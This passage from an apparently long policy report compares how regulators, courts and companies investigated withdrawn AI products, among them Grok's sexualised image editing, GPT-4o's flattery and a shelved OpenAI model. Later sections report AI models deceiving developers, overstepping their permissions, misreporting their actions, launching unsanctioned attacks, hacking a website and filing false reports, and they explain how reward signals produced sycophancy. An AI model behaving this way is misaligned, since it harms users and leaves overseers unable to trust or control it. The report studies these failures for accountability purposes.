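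The public already suspected that Scatter Lab had misused personal data. Choi reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that civic groups called on 13 January for a thorough investigation. Iruda had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. Kim (2021) explained in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the data came from another Scatter Lab app, which gave dating advice to people who submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service.

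In its decision of 28 April, the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, an average of more than 15,000 each, without deleting or encrypting personal details, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Verdict reported that the users included 200,000 children under 14 and that some of the training data, including names, had ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub. The people these users chatted with may never have used either of the apps from which Scatter Lab took the conversations.

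The PIPC also described how Iruda picked its replies from a collection Scatter Lab had built of about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties. If a sentence still contained an address, Iruda could repeat it to a stranger, which helps to explain the leaks. Developers of similar chatbots can learn from this to clean the stored replies as well as the training data.

The PIPC found eight violations of the privacy law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). That is about 15 US cents for each user whose chats the company took. A main legal point was that a privacy policy's general mention of developing new services did not give Scatter Lab permission to train a chatbot on people's private messages.

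The violations all concerned personal data, although many people had first complained about Iruda's bigotry. The decision did not establish whether the abusive answers came from the collected chats, users provoking the chatbot, or poor filters. A privacy regulator has no particular reason to find out, and no other Korean authority published an investigation of the answers.

### DeepSeek's app in South Korea

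DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025 and suspended new downloads there on Saturday 15 February. According to Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, a PIPC official, Nam Seok, said that DeepSeek had noticed its own shortcomings and acted voluntarily. Governments, however, often describe such a step as a ban.

DeepSeek was publicly known at the time to keep its users' data on servers in China (Fortune, 2025). Officials had also found that some data reached ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but didn't yet know what the data was. People who already had the app could keep using it. The PIPC could only advise them not to enter personal information until it finished investigating, according to Asia Economy's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

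On 24 April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without informing the users or getting their consent. Everything users typed into the chatbot went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve security and the app's design. The PIPC replied that this didn't require sending whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

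DeepSeek stopped sending existing users' prompts to Volcano Engine only after the PIPC intervened. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the date as 10 April and Asia Economy as 10 March. On either date, the transfers had continued for more than three weeks after the company suspended downloads. Only the investigation revealed that the suspension had not stopped them.

DeepSeek had also used prompts to train its models without letting people opt out. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) noted that the company said it did not collect data from children under 14, but had no procedure to check anyone's age. DeepSeek also responded to a widespread fear about its privacy policy, which had said that it recorded the rhythm of users' typing. It told the PIPC that it had never done so and had written the clause before deciding what to collect. The press reports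 attribute this explanation to the company and don't mention any test of the app that confirmed it.

The PIPC distinguished between clear violations and weaknesses that might not be illegal. For the violations, it issued correction recommendations, such as deleting the prompts held by Volcano Engine. If DeepSeek accepted these within ten days, they would count as a binding order, and it would have to report on its progress within 60 days. For the weaknesses, the PIPC only recommended improvements, such as appointing a representative in South Korea. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations and reopened downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Economy's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

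In January 2025, DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it had removed its app from Italian stores and that EU law didn't apply to it. The authority found that Italians could still use the website, and banned DeepSeek from processing their data. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the ban was still in force a year later, whereas South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, got DeepSeek to cooperate and correct its service within ten weeks. They suggest that DeepSeek took the PIPC more seriously because the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement. Ireland's regulator also asked DeepSeek for information in January 2025, but a year later Christakis and Raj could find no public information about the outcome.

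### What the public knew before and after

| Case | Known at the withdrawal | Technical and factual findings | Legal findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: stopped testing 19 March 2018, report November 2019 | A test car with an operator at the wheel had killed a pedestrian | Why the software failed to predict her path or brake, what the operator was doing, and how Uber managed safety | None on liability | Uber had already resumed testing with new software, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment |
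| Clearview: left Canada in July 2020, report February 2021 | It copied photos from websites, and Canadian police had used it | 48 accounts, thousands of searches and descriptions of faces kept after photos disappeared, but no accuracy test | No valid consent and no appropriate purpose | Clearview refused to comply, and provincial orders and court rulings followed |
| Iruda: suspended January 2021, decision April 2021 | It insulted minorities and seemed to reveal private data | 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, with personal details left in | Eight violations of privacy law | Scatter Lab paid penalties and relaunched Iruda in 2022 |
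| DeepSeek: suspended Korean downloads in February 2025, findings April 2025 | It stored data in China and sent some of it to ByteDance | Whole prompts went to a ByteDance affiliate, and the app had no opt-out or age check | Transfers abroad without consent, and an inadequate privacy policy | DeepSeek changed the service and reopened downloads |

The NTSB produced by far the most detailed technical findings, partly because it doesn't decide who is liable and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A company therefore risks less by explaining its software to the NTSB than to a regulator that can fine it. But readers can't tell from the report whether Uber broke the law by testing software that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

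The privacy regulators had to decide whether each company had a right to the data, so they traced where it came from and where it went. This was useful for Iruda and DeepSeek, because the harm lay in the data itself, but less so for Clearview, where part of the danger was that the software might identify the wrong person. None of the three privacy investigations measured how often a system failed. The NTSB didn't either, but it explained a single crash in enough detail for an engineer to check whether another car had the same fault.

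### When the findings describe an older system

The NTSB's report described software that Uber no longer used. Uber had resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted the report. By then, the software kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber had also put a second person back in each car.

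Uber hadn't needed to wait for the report, because the investigators told it about safety problems as they found them. The delay mattered more to other companies with cars on public roads, which until then had only the preliminary outline of May 2018. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the fault. Uber told the NTSB that, in a simulation of the crash with its newer software, the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). But when the report came out, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 44 mph.

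DeepSeek had changed much of its service before the PIPC published its findings, adding an opt-out on 17 March and submitting a new privacy policy on 28 March. The findings still came out four days before DeepSeek reopened downloads, so new users could read what had gone wrong before they installed the app. Scatter Lab's relaunched Iruda generated its own sentences instead of picking them from a collection. This made the PIPC's account of the old mechanism less relevant to the new product, but its ruling on consent remained relevant.

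Clearview is the opposite case, because its database still existed after its Canadian service had ended. The commissioners' report in February 2021 was early enough to matter to everyone whose face was still in the database. The delay came after the report, when almost four years passed before the first court ruling on the provincial orders.

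## One product, many regulators: Grok's image editing in 2026

Uber, Clearview, Scatter Lab and DeepSeek faced different investigators over different products, so it's hard to tell how much the investigator affected what the public learned about each case. Grok's image editing allows a closer comparison. Around New Year 2026, the chatbot produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. Its owners restricted it in a few steps that January, and authorities on three continents responded very differently.

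### From a new button to a paywall

xAI develops Grok, and X Corp., a company in the same group, runs the social network X. People can use Grok privately inside X or through Grok's own app and website, or publicly by tagging the @Grok account in a conversation on X.

The fullest chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. A button for editing images followed.

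| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people have posted |
| 28 December | The companies learn that people are using Grok to make sexual images without consent, and X starts its crisis protocol |
| About 29 December | Elon Musk announces the editing feature |
| About 4 January 2026 | xAI tightens its filters against sexualised images of children, according to its lawyers |
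| 8 January | xAI blocks @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limits its image generation to X's paying subscribers |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the private versions of Grok |
| 20 January | Restrictions on showing real people in revealing clothes are in force worldwide by this date, according to the lawyers |

The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got around the filters with harmless-sounding wording. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the trouble started when it did. The button sent people to Grok's website, but the images that caused the outcry came mainly from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures for about eight months. Perhaps the button and Musk's announcement showed millions of people what Grok could do, or xAI changed a filter in December, but nobody outside the company has established which.

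The restrictions count as a voluntary withdrawal because no binding order required them, but xAI never took the whole tool down. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that the tool could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and post the videos on X.

### Who counted the images

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studied a sample of the images posted on X. It estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, or about 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Press reports cited by the Canadian commissioner gave a total of 1.8 million for much the same period, or more than 100 a minute.

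AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Over half showed scantily dressed people, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. By 13–14 January, the share showing scantily dressed people had fallen to almost 10%.

These figures don't show how many images were illegal. A sexualised picture may show an invented adult, or someone who asked for it, and software or a researcher has to guess at ages. The commissioner took no position on the volume. But all the estimates are very large, and AI Forensics' two samples are a rare case of outsiders measuring a failure before and after a company restricted its product. AI Forensics could do this only because @Grok posts its pictures in public.

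The companies' own figures were much less informative. X told the commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That count leaves out posts that nobody reported. xAI, which had about 1.3 million daily users in Canada, said it had no reliable way to produce such a breakdown for Grok's own app and website.

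### Three governments that restored access

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so in mid-January. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. Indonesia's communications ministry said X had sent it a letter describing steps against misuse, and warned that it could block Grok again if it found new violations. Malaysia's regulator also cited safeguards that X had added.

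None of the three governments appears to have published the company's full promises, a test of the new safeguards or an account of what went wrong. While the block lasted, each had considerable leverage and could have made access conditional on receiving the old filter settings or the pre-launch tests. As far as the public can tell, they asked only for better behaviour.

This approach has some merit. The governments wanted the images to stop, and a regulator without the staff to analyse an image model may do better to get a quick promise and keep the threat of a new block. But the promise was hard to check. According to the companies' lawyers, the restrictions people in Jakarta relied on were the same as those in the Netherlands, where testers got past them in March.

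### What Canada found

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January, the day after xAI extended its block to every version of Grok. The Commissioner published the findings on 11 June.

The most useful findings concern privacy impact assessments, in which a company works out how a product might harm people's privacy. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, Grok's image model until July 2025, but didn't add its successor, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account just another way to reach the same functions. The commissioner disagreed. When someone makes a picture privately, others see it only if that person shares it, whereas @Grok posts the picture to everyone who can see the conversation.

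xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its filters, it relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace abuse to an account and close it. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. It had not considered that a large number of users might make them at once. Another developer could take a practical test from this, and ask whether its own risk assessment assumes that abuse will be rare and that the threat of losing an account will deter it.

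The commissioner also criticised the response. X started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but the companies took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. At CCDH's estimated rate, Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day during that period. X nevertheless cited the episode in its revised assessment as evidence that its incident response protocol was effective.

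In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the original number. If that number was close to CCDH's estimate, Grok would still have been producing more than 130,000 such images a day. If X was counting only posts that users had reported, the remainder might be a few hundred. xAI gave no figures on how well its measures worked on Grok's own app and website.

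The companies argued that users, not they, were legally responsible for what users made. The commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as a business, so they needed valid consent from the people in the pictures and had not obtained it. The commissioner also found that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to let a tool make sexualised deepfakes without verified consent. The companies disagreed and said they were taking all reasonable steps.

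The companies also refused the main recommendation, which was to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show the safeguards were sufficient. They accepted the others, including an annual audit by an independent third party, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. They also described new safeguards, including better detection of requests to undress people and tighter limits for people who don't pay. The commissioner noted that the companies had written only that these "will improve" detection, and so had not shown that they worked. The commissioner therefore found the complaint well-founded but not resolved.

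The commissioner relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and the findings mention no tests of Grok by the commissioner's staff. They establish that xAI misjudged the risk of large-scale misuse, which is probably part of the root cause. But they leave out why the filters failed against indirect wording, whether anyone at xAI had tried such wording before launch, and who approved the button.

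### A denial and a video in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February to demand that they stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from making child abuse images. It received no answer at first, and on 19 February it asked a court in Amsterdam for an urgent hearing.

The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's image generation permitted either kind of image. When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its own tests had shown otherwise but gave no details. The lawyers wrote back the same day, asking for the account, the exact prompts, the dates and the results.

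After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and used it to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Grok didn't check whether he had agreed. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) treats the video and the denial as coming from the same day, but its own chronology puts the denial three days before the video. The discrepancy hardly helps the companies, since they maintained their position at the hearing on 12 March.

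The judge, E.A. Messer, found other problems with their defence. The companies asserted that Grok could not make child abuse images, but also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They said their January measures applied to Grok inside X and on its website, and it was unclear why they didn't mention the standalone app. They also said they had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because the law prohibits it. They may well be right about the law, but without those tests they had no direct evidence for their most serious claim. A regulator that wants such a claim tested would first have to arrange a lawful way to do it.

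The companies also said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X refused them. Messer did not think this removed the doubt. By then the companies had the exact prompts, so xAI might have blocked those particular requests. The refusals could also be due to chance, or to a difference between Grok inside X and the version Offlimits had used. Even 300,000 clean trials would only put an upper limit on how often something happens, and a single video can disprove a claim that it is impossible.

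On 26 March Messer ruled for Offlimits because there was "reasonable doubt" about whether the safeguards worked. Unlike the criminal standard of proof, this test required Offlimits to show good grounds for doubting the safeguards, and then required the companies to show that the safeguards were effective.

This resembles the burden that US federal courts place on a defendant under the voluntary cessation exception. In both places the company has to support its assurance with evidence, since it is the one that knows how the system works. But an American judge asks whether conduct that has stopped will start again, whereas Messer asked whether it had stopped at all. And the American rule only keeps the case open, while in Amsterdam doubt about the safeguards was a main reason for the injunction.

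Messer prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands, unless they expressly consent, and from making child abuse images there. X may not offer Grok while xAI is in breach. Each of the three companies, two American and one Irish, faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Messer added that the companies would have nothing to pay if the images were as impossible to make as they claimed.

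The case took five weeks from application to ruling, far less than the Canadian investigation, and produced an enforceable order. But this was an interim proceeding, in which a judge decides what is plausible from the parties' documents and arguments. The ruling contains good evidence of one failure in March but almost nothing about what caused the failures in December. The companies must explain in writing to Offlimits, but not to the public, how they comply.

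### Ofcom's own tests and a narrower case

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but said it would continue investigating to "get answers into what went wrong and what’s being done to fix it". It sent X legally binding requests for information the following week.

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other or find through a search service. Canadian privacy law applied to every version of Grok that used people's photographs, so the Canadian commissioner could investigate the standalone service too.

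Ofcom examined the product itself, a step the Canadian findings don't describe. It announced in its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates from time to time, that its researchers would use accounts it controlled to study X, and Grok on X, in February and March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) dates this announcement to 17 February. By then the January restrictions were in force, so the researchers could test only the restricted Grok. Ofcom has published no results.

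According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator had found that some pornography behind X's age gates remained accessible, under specific conditions, to accounts that had not proved their users were adults. X changed the gates immediately when Ofcom raised this. On 14 October, Ofcom stopped assessing whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, stating that it was "making no findings" on them. It may return to them if new information comes to light. It is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

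Ofcom said it narrowed the case because X had fixed the age gates and a narrower case would move faster. It also said that the fault in the age gates was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X's repair of the age gates therefore helped end part of the case, but Ofcom kept the duties that matter most for the Grok images in the investigation.

Still, the part of the case that Ofcom set aside covers more than age gates. When Ofcom opened the case, it planned to examine whether X properly assessed the risks to children, including before any significant change to its service. X could repair its age gates in October 2026, but that doesn't change whether it had a proper children's risk assessment when the "Edit Image" button appeared in December 2025. Ofcom also didn't say in its notice how long the gates had been faulty or how many children had got past them.

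Other inquiries may fill some of this gap. Ofcom planned separate research in the summer and autumn on what child accounts can see on X. On 8 September, five weeks before Ofcom narrowed its case, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its first formal investigation under its Online Safety Code, into X's age checks (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026). As of 2 December, Ofcom's own case was still open, without provisional findings, and Ofcom aimed to publish an update before the end of the year.

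### Cases without a decision

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The order to keep Grok's records expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

Even so, some of the evidence is public, because large platforms must publish reports on the risks they create. X has produced three for European regulators, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item", the same rating that xAI's privacy assessment gave similar risks. Snap could blame a copying mistake for its chatbot's risk rating, but that would be less convincing for two documents from two companies.

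Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or so closely tied to it that X had to include it. Only the Commission or a court can settle that, and every other platform with a built-in chatbot would benefit from the answer. Vergnolle also writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". These would point to different root causes, and after eleven months nobody has published evidence showing which is true.

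Two privacy regulators are also investigating. Britain's ICO opened a case on 3 February that covers both the development and deployment of Grok, so it could reach the training and testing that lie outside Ofcom's powers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the sexualised images the same month, having ended its 2024 case over Grok's training data when X made a promise to a court. Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision in these investigations.

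In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January and gave it five days to explain what it was doing (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In the letter, Bonta acknowledged that xAI had taken some steps (CalMatters, 2026). In February he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and he told Reuters that stopping does not give a company "a pass" on what it has already done. That is why a withdrawal should not end a case. California has not announced an outcome.

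The newest cases came on 23 November, ten months after the restrictions, when the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately removing safeguards from Grok's image generator. They want damages as well as stronger protections, so the January restrictions can't make their cases entirely moot. The company says it condemns such content and will pursue the people who make it.

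Four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them have also brought a proposed class action in San José. xAI wants the judge to halt it and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. If any of these suits reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand records showing whether someone removed a filter. Those records could help establish whether xAI was careless, which would be consistent with the Canadian findings, or made a deliberate choice, as the two states allege.

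### Speed, disclosure and effect

| Authority | Time taken | What the public can read | Effect on Grok or X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | About one to three weeks until access returned | Short statements | A temporary block, then access on the strength of X's promises |
| Amsterdam District Court | Five weeks from the application | A reasoned interim ruling with evidence of a failure in March | A ban with daily penalties |
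| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Just under five months | Findings on risk assessments, the response and consent | No suspension, but promises of audits and quarterly reports |
| Ofcom | Nearly eleven months so far | Progress notices, and no findings | X repaired its age gates |
| European Commission | More than ten months so far | The announcement of the case | An order to keep records |

The largest improvement that anyone outside the companies measured came before all the decisions in the table. The share of scantily dressed people that AI Forensics measured fell from over half to almost 10% by 13–14 January, when Ofcom's investigation was a day or two old and Canada's had not begun. Public outrage, the first national blocks and the threat of investigations probably all pushed the companies to act. The later cases mainly added knowledge, plus the Dutch order. Without them, the public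 would have had the companies' word that the restrictions worked, and no official account of the risk assessments.

The authorities differed in too many ways for us to conclude that Canada chose the best method. The Canadian commissioner can't impose a fine and asked two fairly narrow questions. Ofcom can impose very large fines, so it has to build a case that will survive an appeal. The Amsterdam judge needed only to decide what was plausible. Vergnolle points out that the European Commission is also under political pressure from the US government, which wants it to enforce its platform law less strictly.

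The cases also weren't independent. xAI was already under the Dutch order and several other investigations when it told the Canadian commissioner about its new safeguards, so nobody can say which of them prompted the change. Because Grok kept changing, AI Forensics' samples, Offlimits' video and Ofcom's tests came from different versions, and a failure in March can't be used to estimate how often the January version failed.

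The comparison is also unfair to the authorities that haven't finished their investigations. Ofcom has its own test results and X's answers to binding requests, and the Commission has a year of preserved documents. Either could still publish a much more detailed account than Canada's commissioner did, including the test records and filter changes missing from the Canadian findings. Developers who added image editing to their own products in 2026 had to do so without that detail.

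## When the company's own account is the only one

Investigators on three continents looked into Grok's image editing. Most faulty AI models get no outside investigation, so the public has to rely on whatever the company chooses to publish. Some companies publish detailed and candid post-mortems, but outsiders can rarely check them.

### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first post about the episode. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

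The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good post-mortem of a server outage. The post explains how OpenAI trains a model after the initial stage. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may reward correctness, for example, and another safety.

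The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

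Which answer a model learns to prefer can depend on the weight of each signal. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.95. If clicks count for a share *w* of the total, the honest answer scores 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.25*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.31, so raising the share from 25% to 35% would reverse what the model learns from this pair. OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave each signal, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the clicks alone were enough to make flattering answers score higher.

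OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. But this comparison relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just used in training, so flattery was more likely to improve the results than to show up as a problem.

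Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose its good metrics over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's admission that it ignored a warning is probably the most reliable part of the post, since a company has little reason to invent one. It also identifies a management decision without which the failure would not have happened. By contrast, OpenAI called its explanation about reward signals an "early assessment" and doesn't appear to have published a final one.

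The company promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and hallucination, as a reason to block a launch, even if other results looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

An outsider could check whether OpenAI announced its updates, but not much else. The post doesn't state how many testers had doubts, what they wrote, who overruled them, or by how much users preferred the new version. Their warning could have been one vague remark or several pages of alarming conversations. OpenAI also didn't publish how many users the model had encouraged to do something rash. Only OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the model without the click signal.

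A court might obtain some of the missing records. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). But to get records about the April 2025 update, the states would have to show that the update was relevant to their claims.

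### The lines that xAI blamed

xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts was shorter but in one respect more useful. On 8 July 2025 the @Grok account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and that they had stayed active for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI named the lines it held responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

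Because xAI named the lines, outsiders could run part of the experiment. A developer with access to Grok could add the lines to a prompt and see what Grok wrote. However, the developer would not have the code that assembled the real prompt or the posts Grok had read, and couldn't rule out that xAI had changed the model in the meantime.

The account also has weak points. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but an instruction to be blunt doesn't normally make a chatbot praise Hitler, so Grok's training may well have contributed. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared exchange Grok had introduced the antisemitism, with no bigoted post to imitate. xAI had also recently added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July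 but did not list it among the causes.

In May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up South Africa, xAI promised to review changes to the prompt before they took effect and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, the old instructions went live. xAI did not explain whether its reviewers missed them or the review didn't cover this kind of update. Those are different management failures, and no regulator appears to have published findings on which one occurred.

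### What Cruise's lawyers and the prosecutors concluded

A company can make its account more credible by paying outsiders to write it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did this after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily stopped operating its driverless cars across the country.

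Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car. It published their work in January 2024, less than four months after the collision. The engineers found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Another developer could use this finding much as it could use the NTSB's report on Uber.

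The lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They found that the employees who met officials on 3 October already knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. Cruise tried to show the officials the video instead, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone.

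Federal authorities later took a harsher view. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under an NHTSA consent order because its written crash reports had left out the dragging. That November, under a deferred prosecution agreement, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms.

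The lawyers and the prosecutors largely agreed on the facts but differed on intent, which mattered most for Cruise's legal position. Cruise chose and paid its lawyers, so the criticism in their report deserves more weight than the parts that favoured their client. The admission is also imperfect evidence, because Cruise negotiated its wording to avoid a trial. But companies seldom admit to a crime, and this admission went well beyond what Cruise's own investigation had concluded. With only the lawyers' report, the public would have learned how the car failed but would have had a milder picture of what the company did afterwards.

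### A model that never reached the public

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, acting on its promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had been due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This was not strictly a withdrawal, because the model had not yet been released.

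Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its own actions honestly. A model that does poorly on both is particularly worrying because it may overstep its instructions and then hide it. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress rather than to stop launches, so its practice seems to have changed.

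It's harder to tell how strict OpenAI's standard for release was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the day the news broke. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Without scores for both GPT-6 Astra and Astra 6.1 on the same tests, nobody outside OpenAI can judge why one was fit for release and the other wasn't.

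Jain explained what the tests found but not why the model behaved as it did. One guess is that a reward for finishing tasks outweighed the rewards for honesty and restraint, which would resemble OpenAI's theory about GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate post-mortem for GPT-6.1 Astra. It does publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, for systems it deploys. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the successor models and includes a section on deception.

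The cause of the problem still matters after the model is shelved, because OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that outsiders have to take the company's word that it will fix the problem. He argues that governments should assess such models before release.

Hardly anyone could force OpenAI to explain itself. A private plaintiff would need to have been injured, which is unlikely because the model stayed inside the company. The AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model if the developer provides access, but it cannot demand access. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access from developers of general-purpose models, but its authority depends on the model being offered in the EU, and OpenAI could argue that this one never was. The evidence may still be intact, since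 OpenAI could keep the weights, test results and training records for as long as it likes, but no authority has publicly ordered it to keep them.

A model can affect people outside the company even when it isn't on sale, so an investigation may still be needed when a company's tests catch a fault in time. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

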